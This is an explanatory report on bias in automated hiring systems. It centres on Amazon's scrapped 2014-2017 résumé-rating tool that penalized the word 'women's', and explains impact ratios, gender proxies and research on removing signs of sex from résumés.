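# Amazon's recruiting tool and other biased hiring systems as cases of AI harm at work

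## How employers screen applicants with software, and what counts as bias

A hiring system is software that advertises jobs, or that scores, ranks or rejects the people who apply for them. The simplest kind applies fixed rules, such as rejecting anyone who answers "no" to "Can you work weekends?" Other systems learn from past applications which features to reward, and some of the newest use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to judge résumés. A few large firms write their own systems, as Amazon did between 2014 and 2017 with a tool that marked women down for technical jobs. Many employers buy from a vendor, a company that sells the same product to all its customers.

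Bias in hiring is older than screening software. Researchers have documented it in how people read résumés and judge whether a candidate "fits", and vendors often market their software as the cure. But a flawed scoring program affects every application it processes, so it can affect many more applications than one prejudiced recruiter does.

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary widely. SHRM, the US association for human resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 27% of organizations use AI in recruiting and 39% use it somewhere in HR. The share using it somewhere in HR is 60% among the largest organizations and 33% among small ones. MyPerfectResume, which sells résumé services, polled 1,000 HR employees who take part in hiring and workforce decisions. Its report, *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who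 Gets Cut* (2026), puts the share of employers using AI in hiring decisions at 73%. SHRM's figure of 27% is the better estimate for employers because its sample is larger and its questions separate recruiting from the rest of HR.

The share of applicants screened by software is probably higher than that, because big employers receive more applications and use more AI. SHRM's question about AI also left out many of the fixed-rule filters that online application forms have used for years.

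### One application, from advertisement to decision

Suppose a woman is looking for work as a pharmacy technician, and a large drugstore chain is hiring. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, divides the hiring process into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and the offer.

Software can play a part in hiring before a job seeker knows the job exists. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists drafting job descriptions among the current uses of AI, and the requirements in a description can later become the criteria for matching candidates. In the next stage, sourcing, advertising software chooses who sees the post, and matching software suggests likely candidates to the recruiter. If the advertisement never reaches a job seeker, she does not apply, and none of these systems has a record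 that she was passed over.

For *Hiring Technologies*, Duarte, Janardan and Rieke (2021) completed online applications at large employers of hourly workers, such as Walmart, Amazon, CVS and Walgreens. The applications begin with background information and consent, followed by screening questions, work experience, demographic details and then tests. Virtually every employer manages this process with an applicant tracking system, a database that holds each application and its progress. The screening questions may cover the hours an applicant can work and the pay she wants, and Duarte and colleagues think employers who filter on those answers are probably turning away qualified people. Some tests simulate the work, some describe an awkward situation and ask what the applicant would do, and some try to measure her personality. The researchers could see no connection between many of the questions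 and the essential tasks of the job, and they found this problem was worst in the personality tests.

Next the software scores her. One program extracts jobs, dates and skills from her résumé, and another compares them with the job description and produces a number. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* gives a typical speed of about one résumé per second, so 300 résumés take five minutes. The chain can set a cut-off and automatically reject everyone below it. It can also just sort the applications by score, but a recruiter who has time for 40 will never open the one in 200th place.

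In a survey of nearly 1,400 full-time workers covered by HR Dive, 34% of companies used AI for interviews, and half of those let it conduct the interview. Some employers also used it to analyze a candidate's language and tone. Background checks and the offer come last, and a person usually makes the offer. Duarte and colleagues observed that hiring tools often automate rejections but rarely automate the decision to hire. The survey is consistent with this. Of the companies using AI, 35% reject candidates on its recommendation at any stage, and another 39% do so only in the early stages.

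In the same survey, 71% said they keep human oversight of the process. That oversight is limited, because the human reviews only the applicants the software has let through. *Resume-ing Control* cites a warning from earlier research that the real decision often lies in how an AI frames, filters and orders the candidates before anyone looks. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reported in November that AI filters reject the vast majority of applications.

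### Labels and proxies

Where the scoring program follows fixed rules, someone at the chain or the vendor chose them and could, in principle, list them. Many matching systems instead rely on supervised learning, as *Study of the influence of a biased database* (2025) explains. The developer supplies past applications, each with an outcome called the label, and the program adjusts itself until its predictions agree with those labels.

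The label the developer picks largely determines what the model learns. "Was hired" is the easiest to collect, but it records what past recruiters decided, so a model that predicts it perfectly has learned to imitate them, including their prejudices. An employer who wants staff to stay might use "still employed after a year", and one who cares about quality might use managers' ratings. These labels come closer to what the employer wants to know, but they exist only for people who got the job, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

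Deleting sex, race and age from the data doesn't work well as a precaution against bias, because other features, called proxies, carry the same information. Suppose that 30 of every 100 women in the data have a year's gap in their work history, compared with 5 of every 100 men. If the data has equal numbers of women and men, 30 of every 35 people with a gap are women, so a program that takes off points for gaps mostly penalizes women, even with sex deleted from the data. Duarte and colleagues also concluded that removing sensitive characteristics is not a solution. They added that the vendors' case deserves consideration too, since software might reduce the bias of one person judging another.

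### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the impact ratio

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as sex, as a program would if it subtracted ten points from every woman's score. Disparate impact means using a rule that is neutral on its face but disadvantages one group more than others, and that the job does not justify. *Select Issues*, written by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to explain how Title VII applies to algorithms, gives the standard example of a physical agility test that every applicant must pass and that screens out a disproportionate number of women. The EEOC is the federal agency that enforces Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

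Back at the drugstore chain, 200 men and 100 women have applied, and the scoring software passes 60 of the men and 18 of the women. The selection rate is the number who pass divided by the number who applied:

- men: 60 / 200 = 30%
- women: 18 / 100 = 18%

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, which gives 18 / 30 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the usual name for such a disparity. To reach 0.8, the software would have had to pass 24 women, six more than it did.

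A ratio of 0.6 is a warning sign of bias but doesn't prove it, partly because chance can produce the same gap. If the software passed men and women at the same underlying rate, a gap of twelve percentage points or more would still turn up about one time in 40 with groups of this size. With half as many applicants, and 30 of 100 men and 9 of 50 women passing, the ratio is still 0.6, but chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in nine. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, ran simulations in which the groups did not differ at all, and the rule still often flagged adverse impact.

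An unusual applicant pool can also make the ratio misleading. If a recruiting drive brought in 40 of the 100 women, and none of the 40 holds a registration that the job legally requires, then all 18 successful women come from the other 60. Their success rate is 30%, the same as the men's. Under the federal text on the rule, in the edition published for the EEOC (2024), a low ratio may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool untypical.

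A real disparity between groups may still be lawful. Once a claimant has shown that a hiring practice causes the disparity, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the claimant can still try to prove that another available practice would serve the employer as well with less impact on the group, according to an EEOC letter on the procedure.

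A good ratio isn't strong evidence of fairness either. An employer that passes 30% of 20,000 men and 27% of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.9, but in groups that large, such a gap would almost never arise by chance. Ratios also multiply from stage to stage. If women get through the form, the scoring and the interview at 0.9 times the men's rate each time, every stage meets the 0.8 threshold, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. A process can also have a good overall ratio when one stage has a bad one. The federal agencies look at the total first and, if it seems fine, usually don't examine the separate stages. They can therefore miss a screen with a ratio of 0.6 if the interview round favors women, even though the women rejected by the screen never got an interview.

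Evidence on the ratio in real data comes mainly from one large study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It covers 4 million applications by 3 million people, all screened by algorithms from a single vendor. Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants by US standards. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%.

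In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News Service). The office objected that the guidelines allow liability for effects alone and so push employers towards decisions based on race. It reads the law as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. That reading would matter especially for hiring software, because a model can produce a large gap between groups that nobody intended.

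The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, effective January 2027. The proposal has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The statute itself bans disparate impact, so rejected applicants and state agencies could still sue over it.

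### Who can see what

To calculate 0.6, someone needs the sex and the result of all 300 applicants. Very few people are in a position to have both.

The engineers who build the system have the fullest view of it, because they know the label and the features and can run the program on any set of applications. But a vendor's engineers may never learn whom its customers hired, and one product often combines parts from several vendors, which makes it hard to tell which part introduced a bias. *Invisible Filters* (2025) cites a 2020 review of commercial hiring algorithms by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that vendors frequently disclosed no meaningful technical documentation and offered no evidence for their claims of fairness. In *Select Issues*, the EEOC advised employers to ask the vendor about selection rates, but cautioned that an employer could be liable even if the vendor's answer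 was wrong.

Recruiters usually see a ranked list of applicants, perhaps with scores. A recruiter may notice that the top 40 names are nearly all men but not know how many women applied, or why the software ranked anyone where it did. The employer's applicant tracking system holds much of that information, and the federal guidelines tell employers to keep records that show the impact of their selection procedures by sex and race. The EEOC has also proposed to drop that requirement.

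Employers also use such software on current staff, to rate their work or predict who will quit. An employee judged this way at least knows her colleagues, hears who got the promotion, and has a manager and sometimes a union to ask, but she mostly lacks access to the data. Bernhardt, Kresge and Suleiman (2022), in *General Comments by the UC Berkeley Labor Center*, wrote that US workers largely had no right to know what data their employers gathered on them or to challenge the decisions that algorithms made with it.

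The drugstore chain rejects 222 people, 140 men and 82 women, and may send them all the same message. A rejected applicant cannot tell whether a person or a program turned her down, what she scored, or how the others fared. Duarte and colleagues found that employers rarely tell applicants why they failed or how they did on the tests, although the software would make such feedback easier to give. Applying elsewhere may not help her find out, because other employers may use much the same software. Among people in the study by Bommasani and colleagues who applied to ten positions, the vendor's algorithms recommended 4% for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce. Someone in that position could easily conclude that she is no good at her job, even if the repeated rejections came from similar software.

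Biased hiring software can be counted as a harm at work even though most of the people it affects are never hired. Title VII covers recruitment and hiring as well as promotion and dismissal. There are also practical reasons. The employer chooses the software and benefits from it. The labels come from the employer's past hires and its managers' ratings, and the software's results shape who joins the staff next. The engineers and recruiters who are best placed to notice a fault are also employees, and could lose their jobs if they make trouble. Rejected applicants don't face that risk, but they have no colleagues, manager or shop steward to turn to.

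The people who know about a fault can therefore be different from those with the power to act on it. An engineer may have figures that show the fault but lack the authority to withdraw the product, while an applicant may have a right to sue without having those figures as evidence. Two questions apply to every case. Who could detect the harm by obtaining evidence that the system treated a group worse? Who could contest it by pressing for an explanation, a correction, compensation or the system's withdrawal?

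## What Amazon built between 2014 and 2017, and how its bias came out

Amazon's engineers had found the bias in their hiring system by 2015. The public learned of it on October 10, 2018, when Reuters published Jeffrey Dastin's article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. Dastin (2018) relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

### The models and what they penalized

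Amazon began the project in 2014 with a team in its Edinburgh engineering hub that grew to about a dozen people. The company was about to hire heavily, and its workforce more than tripled between June 2015 and the time of the article, to 575,700. One insider said everyone wanted a "holy grail," software that could take 100 résumés and pick the five people to hire.

The team created 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and taught each one to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Some of the insiders said the software gave candidates between one and five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. The models learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men.

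By 2015 Amazon realized that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two all-women's colleges, which the insiders did not name. The models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants share, such as writing common programming languages. According to one insider, they favored verbs that appear more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The models picked up these preferences from patterns in the old résumés, without anyone programming them.

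Dastin does not explain how the team found the problem. A planned test may have revealed it, or an engineer may have noticed something odd. He also does not say how many of the 500 models had the fault, or whether the word "women's" lowered an applicant's rating by a tenth of a star or two whole stars. Nobody outside Amazon can calculate an impact ratio without knowing how many men and women the software rated highly.

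The impact ratio might not have revealed the fault anyway. Suppose a résumé with the word "women's" is half as likely to pass as any other, and one woman in five has the word on hers. If 25% of all other résumés pass, then 22.5% of women pass, compared with 25% of men, and the impact ratio is 0.9. That is above the warning threshold of 0.8, even though the software is penalizing a word for its connection with women. An engineer who can inspect the model is more likely to find such a fault than an official who sees only the totals.

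Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but the insiders said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The system's size suggests why, since 500 models with 50,000 terms each give 25 million combinations of model and term, far too many for a dozen people to read through. "Women's" is an obvious word to check, but an engineer could easily look at "captured" and see nothing wrong.

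Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, because executives had lost hope for the project.

### Whether recruiters used it

The main dispute is over what recruiters did with the software. The insiders said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on its rankings. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates."

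Amazon may not have issued this denial at first. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reprinted what looks like an earlier version of the Reuters text, in which Amazon declines to comment on the software and says only that it is committed to diversity and equality at work. The denial appears in the fuller Reuters text, and Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) quoted it on the day the story broke. Amazon did not elaborate, but Dastin adds that the company did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

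Both accounts could be true, depending on what "evaluate" means. The insiders described the software as a way both to review applicants' résumés and to crawl the web for people worth approaching. Amazon might not have counted the second use as evaluating candidates. That use could still have done harm, since an engineer the software ranked low might never have heard from Amazon. Nobody has published evidence of how many recruiters looked at the rankings, how often, for which jobs, or whether they did so before or after the edits.

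Dastin's article also does not identify any woman who lost a job because of the software. Critics of AI told Dastin that suing an employer over automated hiring could be extremely hard, because applicants might never know the employer used it. One of them was Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Her article *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018) explains that lawsuits over a failure to hire are very rare, and that a person who never got an interview can hardly identify the policy or practice that led to the rejection.

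The timing made a claim even harder. Title VII normally gives a person 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a discrimination charge with the EEOC. When the article appeared, at least 21 months had passed since Amazon disbanded the team. A woman who read it and remembered an old rejection would probably have had to persuade a court to excuse the delay before she could try to prove that the software had rated her.

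### Why Amazon closed the project

Besides describing the bias, the insiders said that problems with the underlying data led the models to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. They said Amazon shut the project down when the software was returning results almost at random.

This is compatible with the claim that the models consistently marked women down. The star ratings could have been useless for finding good engineers and still lower, on average, for women, just as a bathroom scale can give a wildly different reading each morning and still read five pounds too heavy on average.

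Amazon's tool couldn't find qualified people, so executives had good reason to close the project even if it had treated men and women alike. This complicates the usual account, in which Amazon gave up a working product because it was unfair. The insiders' statements don't settle which fault mattered more. Axios gave the failure to find useful candidates as part of the reason for the closure, while the headline of the Fortune article *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (Meyer, 2018) gave only Amazon's inability to stop the discrimination.

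Other retellings depart further from what Dastin reported. Two days after the Reuters article, Goodman wrote that Amazon had "canned" the project after just a year, when the discrimination became clear. That would put the end in 2015, which is when Amazon noticed the problem. The difference affects how one judges the company, because in Dastin's account Amazon found the bias, edited out the terms it knew about and carried on, possibly for more than a year.

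Several accounts also describe the software as more powerful than the insiders did. People Matters' *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* describes it as rejecting women, and Axios called the machine as prejudiced as "the people it replaced". The insiders described a tool that rated candidates and gave recruiters ratings they could look at. They did not describe it rejecting anyone by itself or replacing any recruiters. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* assumes that Amazon was using the software, which the company disputes.

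Goodman also wrote that Amazon had fed the software the résumés of its existing engineers. Dastin instead described résumés submitted to the company, a much larger group that would normally include people Amazon turned down. Neither said which label the models learned to predict.

### How much one article can bear

The case appears constantly in discussions of AI and hiring, but a skeptic can fairly object that it has little evidence behind it. Dastin's sources are anonymous, and his article includes no internal documents, test results or applicant counts. Some of its best-known details, including the verbs "executed" and "captured", come from a single person. The later accounts repeat the same article, sometimes wrongly, so they add no independent confirmation. Former members of a failed project might also have had their own reasons for describing the failure as they did.

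Much of this has a good answer. Five sources is a lot for a story about a team of around a dozen, although Dastin calls them only "familiar with" the project and some may not have belonged to the team. They also reported details that make the story less scandalous, such as the nearly random results and the recruiters' refusal to rely on the rankings alone. Most importantly, Amazon had the records and a strong reason to correct a false report, yet in its published responses it never denied that the models had marked women down. It denied that recruiters had evaluated candidates with the tool and declined to comment on the technology's problems. This doesn't prove the claim, since companies often decline to discuss internal projects, but Amazon could easily have denied it if it were false.

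The article is good evidence that Amazon built the models, that they penalized terms associated with women, and that the company knew by 2015. It is much weaker evidence of harm to applicants, because the one witness account of how recruiters used the software is vague and Amazon disputes it. It provides no evidence on how common such faults are in other companies' software, so showing that hiring systems in general disadvantage women requires other studies.

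The case is most useful for showing who could detect the bias and who could contest it. The engineers could see which words the programs penalized and change the programs. Executives could close the project. Applicants could do none of this. The public learned of the bias from Reuters only after the project had closed, and might never have learned of it if the five people had not talked to Dastin.

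### The systems that came next

One insider told Dastin in 2018 that Amazon had kept a "much-watered down version" of its recruiting software for simple chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. Another said the company had formed a new team in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

Another leak four years later concerned newer software called Automated Applicant Evaluation. Recruiting News Network's *Are laid off Amazon recruiters being replaced by robots?* (2022) described a confidential document about it, which Recode, the technology site of the news outlet Vox, had seen. According to the trade publication ERE (2022), the software predicts which applicants for certain corporate and warehouse jobs will succeed and sends them to an interview without a recruiter's involvement. It reportedly makes these predictions by looking for applications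 that resemble the résumés of high-performing employees.

ERE calls the 2014 system an earlier version of this one. That is plausible, given the second Edinburgh team, but ERE offers no evidence of a technical connection. The news came out while Amazon was offering buyouts to hundreds of recruiters, and Recruiting News Network suggested that the software might have taken some of their jobs. ERE was more cautious, pointing out that a company planning large layoffs needs fewer recruiters anyway.

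The 2021 internal paper claimed "precision comparable to that of the manual process" and said the model was "not evidencing adverse impact". Precision here is the share of the people a model selects who turn out to be good choices. If recruiters and the software each pick 100 people and 70 of each group do well, their precision is equal, but that figure doesn't show how many good applicants each passed over, or how many of those were women. As ERE pointed out, any bias in past hiring could also carry over into the program.

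The statement about adverse impact addresses fairness more directly, and Amazon's staff had the data to test it. But the passage ERE quotes includes no selection rates, group sizes or description of the test. It still suggests that by 2021 Amazon was checking its hiring software for unequal results, a real change from finding a penalized word in a model already built.

Amazon has since described such software on an undated page of its website. The company says that for some types of jobs, a model identifies applicants who can move forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés. By this account, the software cannot reject anyone, because recruiters receive all the other applications and consider them in light of each person's likelihood of success.

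Software of this kind can still put a group at a disadvantage if interview places are limited. If 500 men and 500 women apply for 100 places, the software might fill 60 of them, with 40 men and 20 women, and recruiters might divide the remaining 40 equally. Interviews then go to 60 men and 40 women, so the selection rates are 12% and 8%. The impact ratio for the whole process is 0.67, which is below the warning threshold even though the software rejected nobody and the recruiters were even-handed.

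Amazon's stated safeguards would catch this if they work as described. The company says it checks before launch that each tool benefits different groups similarly, then monitors it for comparable outcomes by sex and race. It also claims that successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses the model that advances applicants. But the page contains no figures for any group and mentions no outside auditor. "More diverse" could refer to sex, race or something else, and the improvement could be large or tiny.

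A newer page from Amazon, also undated but looking ahead to 2026, does give a number for technology that assesses how well candidates fit a job during the initial screening. Candidates who reach an interview this way are 24% more likely to get a positive result from their first round than candidates whom Amazon assesses without it. If 25 in 100 would otherwise succeed, 31 in 100 would succeed with the software. The figure may well show that the software is good at finding people whom Amazon's interviewers like, but it can't show that the software is fair, because it covers only those who reached an interview and does not separate men from women. Amazon promises "regular and rigorous testing" for fairness on this page too, but again gives no results.

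### Selling an AI interviewer

Amazon now offers hiring software to other employers. Its cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced Amazon Connect Talent as a free preview on April 28, 2026. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026) promises employers faster decisions with "consistent objectivity". By September 21, AWS had announced that the product had moved from preview to general availability.

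Amazon Connect Talent is for employers who need to hire dozens or hundreds of people quickly, for example in shops, call centers and warehouses. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs*, the employer supplies a job description, and AI agents turn it into tests and an interview. The employer can change the questions before the interviews start. The applicant then talks to an AI voice for 10 to 20 minutes, at any hour and typically on a phone, and the software chooses follow-up questions based on the answers. It gives the recruiter a score, a transcript, a recording and its reasoning, and the recruiter makes the final decision.

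Amazon has also defended another use of AI by saying that humans make the final decision. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) covered an allegation, first reported by The Guardian, that Amazon made employees base decisions about accommodations for disabled staff on AI processes that did not meet the standards of US disability law. The company replied that its AI makes no final decisions about accommodations. That reply does not address how much the software influences the person who decides. In hiring, for example, a recruiter with hundreds of scored interviews will be tempted to listen only to those with the highest scores.

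AWS argues that assessing every candidate by the same criteria helps reduce "human preconceptions". The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) went further, writing that Amazon had used its hiring science internally to "systematically reduce bias" and was now packaging that approach for customers. Consistency does remove one source of unfairness, the interviewer who is tired or takes a dislike to someone, but the criteria themselves can be biased. The models of 2014 could also have applied the same criteria to everyone, including the word "women's".

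The AWS executive Colleen Aubrey told the Reuters reporter Bensinger that candidates would know AI was screening them. No one could have known that about the system in Edinburgh. Rejected applicants still won't learn how the software scored other people.

Employers who buy Connect Talent receive the scores and complete audit trails, so those that also hold each applicant's sex and race can calculate the impact ratio themselves. A small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable result, and an employer that finds a bad ratio has little incentive to publish it.

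Connect Talent is harder for outside researchers to test for bias than résumé software. In a name-swap test, they can change only the name on a résumé, but two speakers in an interview differ in accent, pace and tone as well as in sex. Connect Talent also adapts its questions to the answers, so two matched applicants may not get the same interview. Goodman wrote in 2018 that nobody could verify vendors' claims to have tested their products for bias, because the software was proprietary. This is still largely true of Amazon's claims, because the company has the results by group but leaves them out of its public descriptions.

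## How a model trained on past résumés learns to mark women down

Most of the résumés used to train Amazon's models came from men. This is the usual explanation for the tool's bias, but it can't explain on its own why the word "women's" lowered an applicant's rating. A model trained on few women's résumés could just as well give the word no weight. Whether the word counts against an applicant depends on what the model predicts, and often on how the company treated women in the past.

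### An invented archive

Suppose a company keeps the résumés of 900 men and 100 women who applied for technical jobs, and 40 of the women's résumés contain the word "women's". The company trains a model to predict whether an applicant was hired.

Suppose first that the company hired 10% of the men and 10% of the women, and that the word made no difference. Then 4 of the 40 applicants who used the word got jobs, as did 96 of the other 960. Both rates are 10%, so the model gives the word no weight, even though 90% of the résumés came from men.

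Now suppose the company hired 10% of the men but only 5% of the women, again whether or not they used the word.

| Résumés | Hired | Not hired | Odds of being hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with "women's" | 2 | 38 | 0.053 |
| 960 without it | 93 | 867 | 0.107 |

The odds are the number hired divided by the number not hired. Dividing the odds for résumés with the word "women's" (0.053) by the odds for those without it (0.107) gives an odds ratio of 0.49, so résumés with the word had about half the odds of success. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability. If "women's" is the only word the model uses, its weight is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, about -0.71. That weight lowers a 10% chance of being hired to about 5%.

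The model penalizes the word because the data leaves out sex. The company hired 5% of the women who used the word (2 of 40) and 5% of those who didn't (3 of 60). If the data included each applicant's sex, the model would give the word no weight and put the whole penalty on being a woman.

Collecting more women's résumés doesn't solve the problem either. If the data had 500 men and 500 women, but each group's hiring rate and the share of women using the word stayed the same, the odds ratio would be 0.60. The word would still carry a penalty because the company hired women at half the men's rate.

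The archive doesn't show why the rates differ. Recruiters may have been prejudiced, or fewer of the women may have had a skill the job needed. If the résumés mention that skill, the model can reward it directly and the penalty on the word "women's" shrinks. If they don't, the model uses the word as a proxy for lacking the skill, which lowers the scores of women who have it.

The shortage of women does make the model's estimates unreliable. Even if every applicant had the same 10% chance of being hired, the company would hire two or fewer of the 40 more than one time in five. The model would then learn roughly the same penalty by chance. The company would hire six or more about as often, and the model would then give the word a bonus. Developers can limit such accidents by pulling the weights of rare words towards zero.

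### Scoring by resemblance

A second kind of model can penalize the word even when past hiring was perfectly even-handed. It measures how closely a résumé resembles those of people the company hired and ignores the people the company rejected.

In the earlier archive where the company hired 10% of each sex, the 100 hires are 90 men and 10 women. Suppose that every résumé contains "software", and that "executed" appears in half of the men's résumés and a fifth of the women's. Among the 100 hires, 47 used "executed" and 4 used "women's". Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two texts are, runs from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts with the same words in the same proportions. If we count only these three words, a résumé with just "software" scores 0.90 against the average hire. Adding "executed" raises the score to 0.94, while adding "women's" instead lowers it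 to 0.67.

Neither word predicts who got hired in this archive, since the company hired 10% of the applicants who used each word and 10% of those who didn't. The usual explanation is right for this kind of model, which rewards "executed" because most of the hires are men and men use the word more.

Published accounts disagree about which kind of model Amazon's tool used. Goodman described a resemblance model and wrote that such software was "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the makeup of the workforce. The Spoke's *Is AI Sexist?*, by a computer scientist at Wellesley College, describes a model that compared successful applicants with rejected ones. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) also attribute the bias to past hiring data in which men were more likely to be hired. They call biased hiring data necessary for such a fault, but the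 resemblance example shows that a mostly male workforce can be enough.

Dastin's article doesn't settle the question, because either kind of model could have produced the penalties its insiders described. The tool's bias is therefore weak evidence that Amazon's recruiters had discriminated against women. They may have, but a resemblance model could have learned to penalize the word "women's" even if the recruiters had chosen fairly.

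### Why deleting the word fails

Amazon edited its models to be neutral to the terms it had found, but this can achieve little. In the unequal archive described earlier, the company hired 10% of men and 5% of women. Deleting "women's" from every résumé in that archive would still leave "executed" in 450 men's résumés and 20 women's. If using "executed" made no difference to hiring within each sex, the company hired 45 of those men and 1 of those women.

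That makes 46 hires among the 470 résumés with "executed" and 49 among the 530 without it. The odds ratio is about 1.07, which gives the word a small positive weight of 0.06. It gets this weight only because it is a sign that the applicant is a man. An engineer reviewing the weights would have little reason to examine it.

One word like this is a poor guide to sex. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, guessing "man" whenever "executed" appears would be right 65% of the time. With ten independent words, each as informative as "executed", the best guess would be right about 85% of the time, and with twenty, about 93%. Real words aren't independent, so each adds less, but a résumé contains hundreds of them. A model that can work out an applicant's sex this well can reproduce most of the gap between 10% and 5% without the word "women's".

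### Removing signs of sex from text

In *Bias in Bios*, the study that made this problem well known, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short web biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained models to predict each person's occupation from the text. Their simplest model correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the model correctly identified, so a recruiter using it to find surgeons would see a group even more male than the profession.

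The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". The gaps between the sexes narrowed and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but large gaps remained in some occupations. A separate classifier could still correctly predict a person's sex from the stripped text 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, in a sample where chance was 50%. One of their models also relied more heavily on the word "women" once the pronouns were gone, much as the penalty in the invented archive moves to "women's" when sex is missing. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting every word correlated with sex would not be feasible.

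The gap in this study likely arose because surgeons and physicians write similar biographies, but a smaller share of surgeons are women. The model therefore counts signs that a person is a woman as evidence for "physician" and misses some women who are surgeons. This can happen even when the labels are accurate. The labels here recorded people's stated occupations, so the gap did not come from a prejudiced recruiter.

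Parasurama and Sedoc found the same problem in 709,000 résumés sent to eight US technology firms. They paired men and women with similar experience, degrees and skills, then removed names, gendered words such as "waitress", and hobbies. They measured how well a classifier could still tell the sexes apart using AUC, the chance that it ranks a random man and a random woman in the right order. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model based on word counts reached 0.75, and a language model, which can also pick up context and style, reached 0.82. Words that indicated sex included "ballet" and "Wellesley" for women, and "forklift" and "sergeant" for men.

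Removing the 10,000 most telling words or other features lowered the language model's score to 0.72, and removing 40,000 lowered it to 0.54, but by then the text was useless for screening. The researchers could lower the score to about 0.7 before a model that predicted callbacks became less accurate. Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the researchers tested the stripped résumés with the original classifier. A new one trained on the stripped text might have used other clues.

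Women and men also differ in how they write, and removing a list of words does not remove those differences. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 6.9 million Chinese résumés and found that women's tended to be shorter, with longer sentences.

Applicants who let AI write their résumés may unknowingly add new clues to their gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave language models 30 real, anonymous job-seeker profiles, each paired with 40 names, and had them write German résumés. They then removed the names and made gendered job titles neutral. A simple classifier could still tell résumés written for men from those written for women, with an AUC of 0.90 for ChatGPT and 0.915 for Gemini, although the qualifications were identical.

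The clearest clue was the German word for a specialist. The models tended to use "Fachkraft", which covers both sexes, for women, and ChatGPT used "Fachmann" more often for men. The researchers had changed "Fachmann" to a neutral form, but it was still a different word from "Fachkraft". Leininger and colleagues caution that such clues don't prove that anyone is treated unfairly. Something, such as a biased label, must also lead a screening model to use them.

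Current language models can pick up such clues without special training. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added hobbies, activities, volunteering and languages to résumés without names and asked models to guess who had written them. The guesses about sex scored between 0.911 and 0.980 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and most of the signal came from hobbies and activities. But the researchers chose the additions to match stereotypes, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so sex would probably be harder to guess from real résumés.

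A newer approach, called concept erasure, changes the numbers that a language model turns words into, rather than the words themselves. It adjusts those numbers until a classifier can no longer predict sex from them, while trying to keep all other information. Older versions blocked only simple classifiers. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods on the *Bias in Bios* data with more flexible classifiers. Even after the best of those methods was applied, the classifiers could still predict sex 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance.

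Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, brought predictions of sex close to chance but also made predictions of occupation less accurate. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced that loss in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. When sex could be predicted correctly only about 56% of the time, roughly chance in this data, their method still identified the right occupation about 74% of the time, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator. Akbari and colleagues also found that erasure reduced accuracy less with more capable language models, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

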